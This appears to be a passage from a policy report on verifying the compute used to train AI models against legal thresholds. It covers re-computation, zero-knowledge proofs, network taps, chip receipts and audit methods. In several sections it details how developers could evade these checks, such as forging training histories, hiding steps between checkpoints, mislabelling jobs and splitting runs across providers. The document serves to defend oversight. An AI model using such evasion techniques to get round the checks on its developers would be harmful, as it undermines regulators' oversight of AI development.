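A developer could also make its model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing the letter, because it gives that text zero probability. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had suppressed. An auditor with that much access could probably check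 the compute directly from the job logs.

Scores are also no help with a model that the company keeps to itself, and OpenAI's loss record includes one of those.

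## Re-running training and proving it cryptographically

Scores and loss are weak evidence of compute because many different runs could have produced the same model. An auditor who has the checkpoints and the training data can get stronger evidence by repeating part of the declared run. If the declared data and settings turn one checkpoint into the next, the auditor knows what that stretch of training consisted of and can count its operations.

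### How sampled re-computation works

Sampled re-computation relies on commitments. A developer commits to a file by giving the auditor its hash, which doesn't reveal the file but lets the auditor detect any later change to it. For a large collection such as a dataset, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each item, hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating this until one hash remains. The developer can then disclose a single document and prove that it was in the committed dataset without disclosing the rest.

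1. Before training, the developer commits to the initial weights, the dataset, the code and settings, and the random seed that fixes the order of the data.
2. During training, it sends the auditor a hash of each checkpoint. The checkpoint has to include the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, because training can't resume exactly without them.
3. Once the auditor has the hashes, it picks some stretches of training at random.
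4. For each stretch, the developer hands over the opening checkpoint and the data. The auditor trains from there and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the developer of the example run saved a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, the auditor would have 96 stretches to choose from. Repeating one would take about 75,000 chip-hours, about 1% of the original run, and cost roughly $150,000 at $2 per chip-hour. More frequent checkpoints make each repeat cheaper but need more storage. Keeping the weights from all 956,000 steps would take about 190 petabytes. Keeping only the latest 100 steps would take 20 terabytes, but the auditor would then have to choose its samples during the run.

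A match confirms the parameter count and the number of tokens for that stretch, which are the two inputs to the short formula. Suppose the developer trained on 23.3 trillion tokens but reported 15.3 trillion, the fraud that a concordance check can't detect. The extra tokens amount to 500,000 steps. If the developer spread them evenly, any stretch the auditor repeated would end at the wrong weights. If it hid them all between two neighboring checkpoints, an auditor who repeated five stretches would have about a 5% chance of picking the stretch that contains them.

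The auditor can close this gap with little compute by testing every checkpoint on the same text. If loss follows a simple power law with an exponent of 0.05, a normal stretch of training near the end of the run lowers it by about 0.05%. The hidden steps would lower it by about 2% at once.

Re-computation covers only the training steps. A developer that used 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data would still pass all of these checks, even though the EU counts that compute.

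### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A chip divides its additions among thousands of parallel threads and combines their results in the order they finish, so the same chip can give slightly different results on the same job. An auditor who repeats the example run on 512 chips instead of 4,096 also changes the order, because the work is split differently.

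One remedy is to accept any result within a set tolerance. To choose the tolerance, the auditor repeats one stretch of training several times, on the same kind of chip and on others, and measures how far apart the final weights are. It then repeats the stretch with something deliberately wrong, such as different data. The tolerance has to be larger than the biggest difference between correct runs and well below the smallest difference between a correct run and a wrong one. Rounding differences grow as training continues, so a longer stretch needs a wider tolerance, which makes forgery easier.

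The other remedy is to fix the order of the additions, so that an honest re-run matches exactly. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports how much this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The slowdown was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. An 8.2% slowdown would add about six days to the example run.

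The slowdown could be greater for large models, which developers often split so that the eight chips in a server share each layer. Those chips add up their results after every layer, and the standard software doesn't do this in a fixed order for large transfers. The available fixes cut the speed of that exchange by 64% or more, but total training time may increase much less because chips can do other work during the exchange.

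Even with a fixed order, hardware sometimes makes silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean about 70 to 740 errors in the example run. A single mismatch is therefore poor evidence of cheating. A dishonest developer could also disguise deliberate changes as hardware faults, and no test yet reliably distinguishes the two.

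### Forged training histories

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed re-computation, which they called proof-of-learning, mainly so that a developer could prove it had trained a model and not stolen it. Their verifier saved effort by repeating only the steps that changed the weights most. In 2022 other researchers showed that a forger could use less compute than real training by starting from a finished model, inventing checkpoints leading up to it, and adjusting the training data slightly until each checkpoint appeared to produce the next. In 2023 Fang and colleagues, several of them from the original team, showed that a forger could also hide false steps among the small updates that the verifier did not repeat.

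These forgers wanted credit for training they hadn't done, but a developer that wanted to under-report could use the same tricks to invent a shorter training history for its model. Committing to the data and its order before training makes this much harder, because the forger can't adjust the data afterwards.

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should regularly store a hash of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each stored hash to a declared run. Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added a check for training data. A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just read, so an auditor can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect on the data the developer declared. Their checks, combined with a random seed that the developer commits to in advance, caught every attack on proof-of-learning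 known at the time.

### Network taps and a sealed room

The developer produces all the hashes in these schemes, so it could prepare a consistent set for one run and use its chips for another. A network tap produces hashes outside the developer's control. An optical splitter copies the light passing through a cable, and a small device hashes the copied traffic and sends the hashes to the auditor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The auditor could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it.

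Stock exchanges already use taps to record trading traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a new way to use them when the two sides don't trust each other's chips. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, wrote the paper as a working draft for agreements between rival countries.

In Cankaya's design, the developer receives a copy of everything the tap sends out and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else. When the auditor challenges a hash, the developer takes the underlying data into a sealed room in its own data center. The room holds at least three small clusters of computers, one that the developer trusts, one that the auditor trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster receives the same data, checks it against the hash and repeats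 the calculation. The chips that do most of the computing get the inputs but not the claimed result, so a compromised chip can't just return the expected answer.

A short verdict, in a format both sides agreed on, leaves the room only if the clusters' results match. Before it leaves, the developer's equipment converts the signal from light to electricity and back, to remove any message hidden in the light or its timing. A developer that can't produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the two sides have to work out whether the cause was a false declaration or a technical fault.

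By default, Cankaya would tap only the network that carries prompts, answers and files into and out of the servers. This suits checks on models serving users. During training, the chips exchange far more data over a separate, faster network, so the auditor would need taps on that network or a boundary around the whole cluster. Cankaya doesn't know yet whether passive splitters will work at those speeds.

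A regulator checking the example run has an easier task than rival countries checking each other. If the regulator and the developer both trusted one audit firm, that firm could re-run the sampled parts of training on ordinary computers in a locked room, without three sets of chips or specially filtered signals.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a room. It lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without disclosing the inputs. The developer could therefore prove that it followed the training procedure it committed to, without revealing the weights, data or model design.

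Proving training cryptographically has required too much compute to be practical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take about 500,000 times as much compute as the training itself. At that rate, the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026 would have needed 28 years to prove the example run. Earlier proof systems also used exact whole-number arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had done.

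Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think both problems come from how researchers built those systems. Their design would leave nearly all the arithmetic outside the proof. The developer first commits to the dataset, the initial weights, and a private description of the model and training procedure. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. A network tap owned by the auditor separately hashes the traffic between servers.

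When the auditor challenges a step, the developer loads the stored weights and repeats that step on ordinary chips. A proof program then checks that the results match the hashes and that a random sample of the numbers follows from the declared operations. If 1% of the numbers in a set were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss them all with a probability of about 10^−20. Sampling cuts the work by a factor of about 82,000. Specialized circuits check each operation by the rounding rules of the 16- and 32-bit formats that the chips use.

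The developer would produce three kinds of proof. A genesis proof shows, on examples the auditor picks, that the committed procedure runs as described from the initial weights. Step proofs test moments throughout the run. The third kind, the ex-ante attestation, is the most relevant to a legal threshold. The developer commits to a maximum FLOP count before training, each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total, and the proof fails if the total exceeds the maximum. In the example run, each step takes 9.6×10^18 FLOP, so a maximum of 10^25 FLOP would limit the run to about 1,040,000 steps.

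The program takes the FLOP per step from the declared model design, not from the chips, so the regulator would have to specify beforehand whether recomputed operations count.

To get around the maximum, a developer would have to train more than it declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a specific check for each way of doing this:

| Undeclared extra | How the auditor could detect it |
|---|---|
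| Wider layers | The hashed weights have the wrong shape, which one check reveals |
| More layers | Results at the last declared layer don't fit, and the servers exchange more data |
| More data | Randomly sampled inputs are missing from the committed dataset |
| More steps | The tap records more exchanges between servers than the declared steps need |

For the developer that trained on 23.3 trillion tokens and declared 15.3 trillion, an auditor who sampled 11 inputs would have a 99% chance of finding at least one outside the dataset. For an excess of 9%, just enough to put the example run over the EU threshold, the auditor would need about 55 samples for the same chance.

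For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. Checks aimed only at a compute threshold would cost $15,000 to $25,000 in all, while a broad set of checks on the whole procedure would cost about $326,000. The larger expense is the slowdown during training, mainly from fixing the order of additions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the slowdown and the extra hashing would cost 2 to 10% of a $100 million run. For the example run, which would have cost about $15 million, the same share is $300,000 to $1.5 million.

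Most of these overhead figures are calculated. The researchers measured parts of the hashing and the slowdown on eight chips, but assumed the speed at which chips can produce proofs. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the chips' own number formats. The researchers call producing one their highest-risk milestone and accept that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a working version is about 36 months away, or mid-2029.

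The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or traffic between chips in the same server. So it couldn't check DeepSeek-V3 or the 1.8×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning that took the example developer's model over the EU threshold.

### Chips that issue receipts

A chip could also count its own operations. In a 2025 series of papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed putting a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip and could enforce rules or sign statements about its work. To help verify training compute, it could sign a receipt for the number of operations between one checkpoint hash and the next. An auditor could add up the receipts along a model's lineage and check whether any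 were missing.

Receipts would settle the most important question about the example run by replacing the developer's utilization figure with a count. The count would include recomputed operations, which the short formula leaves out. Receipts wouldn't help with the millions of chips already in use, because they lack the secure processor.

All of this depends on whether the auditor can trust the processor. Cankaya points out that researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip by altering how the manufacturer treats the silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and makes the change almost impossible to find. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips designed for verification to take six to ten years. They think an open design like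 FlexHEG would avoid relying on a few manufacturers but take even longer, because countries would have to agree on it.

Certain chips can already run code in a protected area and prove to an outsider which code is running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by one of the FlexHEG researchers, proposes extending this to a whole data center and adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties can view. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, combines dedicated verification hardware with a data center that both sides have checked, and thinks this is possible within a few years.

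Another July 2025 report, on verifying international AI agreements, combines six layers of verification to avoid relying on any one technology. One layer is the security built into AI chips, two are devices that inspectors attach, such as network taps and power sensors, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. A cheater who had tampered with its chips would still have to fool the taps and keep its employees quiet. This works only if the layers are independent, and researchers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

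### Checking inference or checking training

In late 2026, researchers disagreed about which kind of verification to develop first. Inference-only verification would show that a data center is only running approved models for users. Training verification would show that a training run kept to agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

Supporters of starting with inference argue that it is easier to verify than training. Servers answering users mostly receive and send short texts, while servers training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. An inspector could therefore limit the connections between servers, repeat a sample of the answers and regularly wipe the machines' memory, so that the servers could do little training. Governments could then pause training without shutting down the services people already use. Lui notes that the AI 2040 plan recommends starting with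 inference and adding verified training later.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into that approach, but doesn't oppose work on it. Training verification is probably harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits. It may also be hard to separate training from inference. Reinforcement learning spends much of its compute generating answers, which is inference, so a developer could generate them in a monitored data center and update the weights on a small hidden cluster. New methods that need less communication between servers could also make limits on the connections between them less effective.

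The choice matters for compute thresholds because inference-only checks can't confirm a training figure. They could still help an auditor check the example developer's report that it spent 11.8 million chip-hours that year answering users' questions. If the developer could prove this, the auditor would have far fewer hours to search for hidden training.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown does not have to wait for either kind of technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading AI companies, with physical access and permission to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. This needs no new cryptography, but companies would have to expose far more secrets than under a zero-knowledge proof.

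### What has run so far

Most of the evidence comes from small tests or from related uses of the same technology:

| Method | What has run | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating sampled training | Small research models | A test on a frontier run by an independent auditor |
| Fixed order of additions | A 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s | A fast method for servers that share each layer |
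| Network taps | Commercial taps in stock exchanges and security systems | Hashing taps that both sides trust, on training networks |
| Sealed room | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A room that can repeat AI training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | One forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, in 13 minutes on one chip | A full training step of a large model |
| FLOP receipts | Chips that prove which code they are running | Chips that count operations and resist tampering by their owner |

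DeepSeek and another AI company, Thinking Machines, have also reported using a fixed order of additions in production training. Thinking Machines reported an overhead of 5%.

The field is growing quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the May meeting, which covered re-computation and zero-knowledge proofs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is more confident than most about what is possible, but Amodo develops these tools. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's survey on LessWrong, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. Today, a treaty to pause training would probably mean closing data centers, and better tools would let them reopen.

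If the developer cooperates, an auditor checking a single declared run could start with the simplest method, which is to re-run sampled stretches of training and check that the results match within a tolerance. The developer has to save the checkpoints, seeds and data order during the run, so the regulator has to ask for them before training begins. If it didn't ask, it has to rely on company records, such as the compute logs that Dean and Larsen want auditors to check.

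## Ways to underreport and the evidence that catches them

A developer's records can understate a model's compute without anyone lying. Auditors separate fraud from error by intent. An engineer who forgets to report a fine-tuning job and a manager who deliberately deletes it from the log understate the total by the same amount, but only the deletion is fraud. Aggressive reporting falls between the two. The developer settles every doubtful question in its own favor and doesn't disclose this.

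### From honest judgment to fraud

A low figure is easiest to defend when it rests on a favorable reading of what counts, because the rules leave room for disagreement. Synthetic data is a good example. Erben and colleagues point to UltraFeedback, a training dataset made with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute, so nobody outside the companies that built those models could work out how much compute went into the dataset. A developer that trains on such data, leaves out its compute and explains why has made an honest judgment. If the developer also leaves out the compute used to generate its own private data for the model, which the Commission counts, its reading of the rules is aggressive at best.

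A low utilization figure can be an honest estimate, an aggressive choice, or fraud. A developer that never measured utilization might honestly assume 35%, since large runs typically reach 30 to 50%. Choosing 35% because 40% would cross the threshold is aggressive. Reporting 35% when the company's engineers measured 40% is fraud.

The omission of a training stage often starts with an honest estimate. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute before pre-training begins, and if a large round of reinforcement learning follows months later, the developer should revise its figure. An engineer may also correctly label a job "research" and learn only later that the released model was built on its checkpoint. Labelling a planned training job as research or customer use, however, is fraud.

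Renting from several providers is fine if the developer adds up the hours. If each affiliate counts only its own share, the company is interpreting the rule aggressively, because the threshold applies to the model. Deliberately leaving a provider off the list is fraud. A developer that builds two models on the same base might assign half of the pre-training to each, which would cut the example run's figure to 4.6×10^24 FLOP. Nothing in the Commission's cumulative count supports that split.

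An undeclared run isn't always a violation, since a provider that honestly estimates its total training compute to be below the threshold doesn't have to send a systemic-risk notice. But a provider has no innocent explanation for hiding a run that its own engineers estimated to be above the threshold.

The public disputes over DeepSeek-V3 and Huawei's Pangu model did not establish that either company had understated its compute. If the accusation against Huawei was true, the company had overstated how much training it did.

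The table applies each misstatement to the example run and the invented account of its developer's year. The last column shows how large an error could remain after the auditor uses the evidence.

| Misstatement | Usual character | Evidence that would contradict it | Error that could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable reading of what counts | Judgment; aggressive if undisclosed | The written counting method, compared with the job log | Up to a third, from recomputed operations, until the regulator says whether they count |
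| Low utilization | Judgment or aggressive if assumed; fraud if the company measured a higher rate | Step times, chip readings, a re-run segment | A factor of 2.9 with only the bill and chip count; almost nothing with matching re-runs and a verified step count |
| Omitted training stage | Error or fraud | Hashes linking each stage to the released model | Work that doesn't change the weights, such as generating data |
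| Training labelled as research or inference | Error, aggressive or fraud | Random checks of jobs, power signals | 2.0×10^24 FLOP after 60 checks; 4×10^23 after 300 |
| Compute split across providers or affiliates | Honest if added up; fraud if the developer hides a provider | Statements from every provider, payments in the accounts, traffic between sites | The whole share of any provider the auditor doesn't find |
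| Compute attributed to another model | Aggressive or fraud | Ancestry tests, settings files naming the starting checkpoint | Later training that the log doesn't link to a model |
| Undeclared run | Fraud, unless the developer honestly put it below the threshold | Chip sales, electricity records, unexplained chip-hours, whistleblowers | 3.7×10^24 FLOP in the unexplained hours; no limit for an unknown cluster |

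The figures for mislabelled work are the smallest amounts that random checks of the 32.9 million declared chip-hours would have a 95% chance of detecting, assuming 35% utilization. After 300 checks, the mislabelled work that could remain undetected is half the amount that would put the example run over the EU threshold, provided the auditor recognizes disguised jobs.

Small errors can also add up. If the example run's true utilization was 37% and the developer forgot to count a round of fine-tuning equal to 4% of the main run, the total would be 1.01×10^25 FLOP, which is just over the EU threshold. Either mistake alone would leave the total under it.

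### Testing the example run with several sources

Suppose an auditor has a cloud provider's bill for 7.37 million chip-hours, serial numbers matching 4,096 H100s, and electricity readings of 9.1 GWh for the site. The bill and the chip count both give a ceiling of 2.6×10^25 FLOP, and the electricity readings give 2.2×10^25. The records come from different companies, so their agreement is good evidence that the developer had no second large cluster at the site.

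All three records would look nearly the same if the chips had run at 40% utilization, which would put the model over the EU threshold:

| Evidence | At 35% utilization | At 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | 7.37 million chip-hours | 7.37 million chip-hours |
| Chips on site | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Electricity | 9.1 GWh | Up to about 1 GWh more |
| Time per training step | 6.6 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
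| Time between checkpoints | 18.2 hours | 15.9 hours |
| Steps in 1,740 hours of training | 956,000 | 1,094,000 |
| Training compute | 9.2×10^24 FLOP | 1.05×10^25 FLOP |

Electricity readings come closest to distinguishing the two cases. At 40%, the chips would do another 1.3×10^24 operations. Even at the highest energy per 16-bit operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100, these would take only about 0.8 GWh, plus cooling, and an H100 would probably use less. An auditor who misjudged the power of the declared servers by 10% would make an error of about the same size.

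If the auditor could trust the training log, they could use it to calculate the training compute. The log records how many steps the model completed, which, together with the model's size and the tokens per step, gives the parameter-based count without any assumption about utilization.

A dishonest developer could have removed 138,000 steps from the log. The auditor should therefore also re-run a segment to check the declared data and settings, and time it on the original cluster, because a smaller one may run faster per chip. If a step takes 5.7 seconds, the declared 956,000 steps would need only about 1,520 hours, and the developer would have to explain what its chips did for the other nine days of logged training.

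Once the segment matches and the times agree, two main uncertainties remain. The regulator has to decide whether recomputed operations count, and the auditor has to check the job log for synthetic data.

The FLOP receipts proposed under FlexHEG would make much of this unnecessary, but not soon. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the FlexHEG series, estimate that chips with the secure processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer begins work on them. Adding a device to existing chips would be faster, but the owner might be able to disconnect it more easily.

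### Runs split between providers

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to find training runs that a customer has divided to avoid a threshold. Seferis and Fist call the practice compute structuring, by analogy with bank customers who break up large transactions to stay below a reporting limit. A customer could run the pieces one after another or at the same time, or disguise training as other work.

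In Seferis and Fist's scheme, the provider first checks three things about each job: the most operations it could perform, its speed, and how fast its machines can exchange data. The provider classifies the job as training if all three are high, and as "potentially training" if only one or two are. Seferis and Fist suggest a cutoff of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26, so that the scheme also catches small pieces of a larger run. The same ratio gives a cutoff of 10^23 for the EU threshold of 10^25.

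The provider then combines a customer's suspect jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer. Disguising a job doesn't help much, because fake activity can only add to its compute, speed and traffic.

This would catch the version of the example run that used three providers for 25 days each. Each provider could have supplied up to 8.7×10^24 FLOP, well above the 10^23 cutoff, and a central body that added the three reports would get 2.6×10^25. But the providers would have to identify the customer and share their reports, which no law now requires for this purpose. Finding the same customer at a competitor is also harder than finding one customer behind several accounts, which *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023)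 suggests providers probably already do because they have to stop people from evading their terms of service.

The speed limit would be difficult to use at the EU threshold. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a customer under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model, which would be out of date by then. Spreading 10^25 FLOP over three years takes about 107 H100s at full speed, or 13 or 14 servers. Inspecting every customer with that many chips would produce a huge number of false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they assume that frontier training costs around $100 million and that fewer than ten providers can support it. The example run would cost about $15 million, and many more providers could probably supply its chips.

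Pieces that run at the same time are harder to catch, because the scheme has to detect the traffic between them. In ordinary training, the copies of a model synchronize after every step, which at 200 gigabytes each time would move about 190 petabytes over the example run. Newer methods synchronize much less often. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, each site in a split version of the example run would send about 550 terabytes.

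That is still far more than a normal training job sends outside its own cluster. Whether the scheme flags the split run depends on the cutoff, which Seferis and Fist would set a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary training. A cutoff 1,000 times lower than that traffic would be 190 terabytes and would catch the run, but one only 100 times lower would miss it. Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to form a regular pattern, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that operators could probably disguise the timing, so total volume is the safer signal.

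Seferis and Fist note that their method would miss a developer who trained the parts of a mixture-of-experts model almost independently, with hardly any traffic between them, and joined them at the end. Researchers have done this only at small scale. It might not count as underreporting under the rule that Erben and colleagues propose, which includes only the largest of the separately trained models.

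Seferis and Fist argue for the scheme by working through possible cases, but report no trial on real cloud data. The scheme also depends on cooperation from providers, and Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. The reports would not include undeclared clusters or developers with their own chips.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners. They cite the Biden executive order, which required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 101,000 H100s. The cluster in the example run was about 1/25 that size. A European register would need a much lower reporting threshold to include every cluster that could perform more than 10^25 FLOP in a few months.

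### Loopholes in a compute disclosure

The AI Futures Project's disclosure scheme covers all of a company's compute, so it could help an auditor find work that the developer has moved or relabelled. Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on it, and their diagram places five at the stage where the company logs its workloads. The other two, outside compute and misclassification, affect the steps between the log and the published percentages.

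Dean and Larsen single out outsourcing and mislabeling because both can happen without explicit deception. They call the problem Goodharting, after the observation that people start to work around a measure once it becomes a target. If research compute counts against a limit, managers may send the work to a contractor or describe a mixed project as safety research, and everyone involved may believe the label.

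According to Lifland, AI research could escape the count if, for example, a company used a competitor's public model to do it, or had its own customer-facing model do it and then brought the results back inside. Either would weaken a cap on research compute. For a training threshold, the closest equivalent is synthetic data from someone else's model. If the example developer paid another company to generate private training text, the Commission would probably count that compute, but the developer's job log would have no entry for it because the work didn't run on the developer's chips. An auditor would have to find the payments in the developer's accounts and ask the seller how many tokens it supplied and which model produced them.

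A company can also underreport its training total by misclassifying compute, for example by recording data generation as customer use. Dean and Larsen count customer use as feeding into training even if the company paraphrases the text first, but an auditor looking for exact copies of customer conversations would miss the paraphrased text. Some customers also don't let the company keep their conversations, so the auditor would have no transcripts to read. If the company hid data generation under such an account, the auditor would have difficulty finding it without checking who owned the account.

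The proposal would partly address this by requiring each report to state explicitly that the company does not use outside compute in this way or misclassify its capabilities work. This would replace a vague category with a specific claim that someone could prove false. Liability for misreporting and the random project descriptions would back up this statement.

Explicit denials take little effort to write, and the Commission could ask for similar ones with a compute figure. A provider might state that no other company generated private data for the model, and that no job labelled as research produced weights or data used in the released version. These statements wouldn't uncover a lie, but they would make it much harder for the company to call an omission a difference of interpretation. Outside compute would still be the more serious gap, because the randomly selected project descriptions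 come from the company's own log.

### Figures that cluster just below a threshold

A regulator with reports from many developers could also check whether compute figures cluster just below a threshold. If the figures vary smoothly, about as many should fall just above the threshold as just below it. A cluster just below it suggests that developers are adjusting either their training runs or their reports.

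Researchers have found such pile-ups where the measurers had a reason to please whoever they were measuring. In Massachusetts, a company responsible for hazardous waste contamination must hire a licensed contractor to score the contamination's severity. Marion and West, in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, found that these scores bunched just below the levels that trigger government oversight. An AI developer has a more direct conflict of interest because it calculates its own figure.

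Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of vehicle emission results dropped sharply at the legal limit. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A change that sudden suggests that the inspectors' readings changed, not the cars' emissions. A regulator that changed a compute threshold could look for the same pattern. The compute used to train a finished model can't change, so a developer whose revised figure falls just below the new threshold should have to explain the revision.

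Bunching doesn't always appear. Colorado relaxed its rules for small emitters of nitrogen oxides in 2011, and their reported emissions showed no significant bunching at the 40-ton limit.

To look for underreporting near the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission could compare the number of reports in two bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, such as 8×10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and 10^25 to 1.25×10^25. Suppose ten of the 12 reports in these bands fall below the threshold. If each report were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least ten falling below would be about 2%. With only four reports, the chance of all four falling below would be about 6%. The Commission may have too few models near the threshold for a useful test, and it would have to request the figures below the threshold.

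Even a clear cluster of reports just below the line isn't proof of misreporting, since a developer can legally plan a smaller run to avoid extra duties. Chip-hours can help distinguish the two. Developers who really trained less should also have used fewer chip-hours, while underreporting would show up as ordinary chip-hours with unusually low utilization. If developers just below the line reported 33% utilization on average while others using similar chips and models reported 42%, the regulator would have good reason to ask all the developers below the line for step times and to re-run a segment of training for some of them.

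*Global variation in GHG emissions disclosure quality* applies three pattern tests to companies' greenhouse gas reports from 42 countries. One checks the figures against Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many datasets begin with 1 and about 5% with 9. The others look for suspiciously small yearly reductions and for effects around powers of ten. Deviations from Benford's law were similar across countries with strong and weak institutions, but the other two tests showed differences.

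Benford's law needs far more figures than regulators are likely to have for large AI models, and yearly reductions don't apply to a run that happens once. The power-of-ten test fits best because the EU threshold, 10^25, is a power of ten. But even without the threshold, a company might prefer to report 9.9×10^24 because it looks smaller than 10^25. A regulator could check for the same effect at 10^24, where no AI Act threshold applies.

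## How financial auditors would approach a compute figure

Pattern tests need many reports, but an auditor usually has to judge one company's figure, and follows written standards to do so. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the audit firms. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues its own version of the international standards. Both sets of standards are for financial statements, but much of the method would work on a compute figure.

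### The claims behind the number

When a company publishes accounts, it makes several claims about each item, which auditors call assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, groups them into five categories. Auditors test them separately because evidence for one may not support another.

| Assertion | Question for the example run | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Did the declared run take place on the declared chips? | Bill, chip count, checkpoints |
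| Completeness | Does the total include every stage and every chip? | Payments, supplier records |
| Valuation or allocation | Did 7.37 million chip-hours yield 9.2×10^24 FLOP, all for this model? | Step times, a re-run segment, job settings |
| Rights and obligations | Did the developer control the chips, or had it leased some to others? | Contracts and leases |
| Presentation and disclosure | Does the report explain the counting rules and estimates? | The written counting method |

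A developer that wants to stay under a threshold has no reason to invent compute, so the reported compute is unlikely to be fictitious. The main risks are that the report leaves compute out (completeness) or measures it wrongly (valuation). Even if all 4,096 serial numbers match the supplier's list, that is no evidence that the chips ran at 35% utilization or that no other chips were used for the model.

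### Deciding how much to test

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* relates it to three other risks. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to error or fraud before any checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss the problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. The standard gives no formula, but textbooks usually multiply the three:

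audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor can change only detection risk, by testing more or testing better. Suppose the auditor of the example run puts inherent risk at 80%, because the figure is close to a legal threshold and depends on an estimate of utilization. A separate team at the developer reviews the job log, so the auditor puts control risk at 50%. To keep audit risk at 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If 2% of the logged chip-hours carried a false label, the auditor would need about 103 random checks to reach that level. Without the review team, control risk would be 100% and the auditor would need about 138 checks.

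The percentages are judgments, and multiplying them treats the risks as independent. Managers who want to hide a training stage can also overrule the team that reviews the log, so the review is least useful against deliberate underreporting. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors have to test a company's controls only if they plan to rely on them. For a developer this close to the EU threshold, the safer choice is to assume the controls don't work.

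### How large an error matters

Auditors often set materiality, the size of error that would change a user's decision, as a percentage of a benchmark such as profit. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025) gives the examples of 5% of profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue for a non-profit organization. Five percent of the example run's figure would be 4.6×10^23 FLOP, but that number has no connection to any decision. The standard's rules for public bodies, whose accounts legislators and regulators use for decisions that aren't purely economic, are a better model. Under those rules, the law and those users' needs influence what counts as material.

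Auditors would treat an error in a compute figure as material if it changed the model's legal class. For the example model, an undercount of 8×10^23 FLOP would be material, but an overcount of any size would not.

The Commission's 30% margin allows an error more than three times that size. The auditor would therefore have to state in the opinion both that the estimate meets the guidelines and that the model may be in the wrong class, because a reader told only the first would think the classification was reliable.

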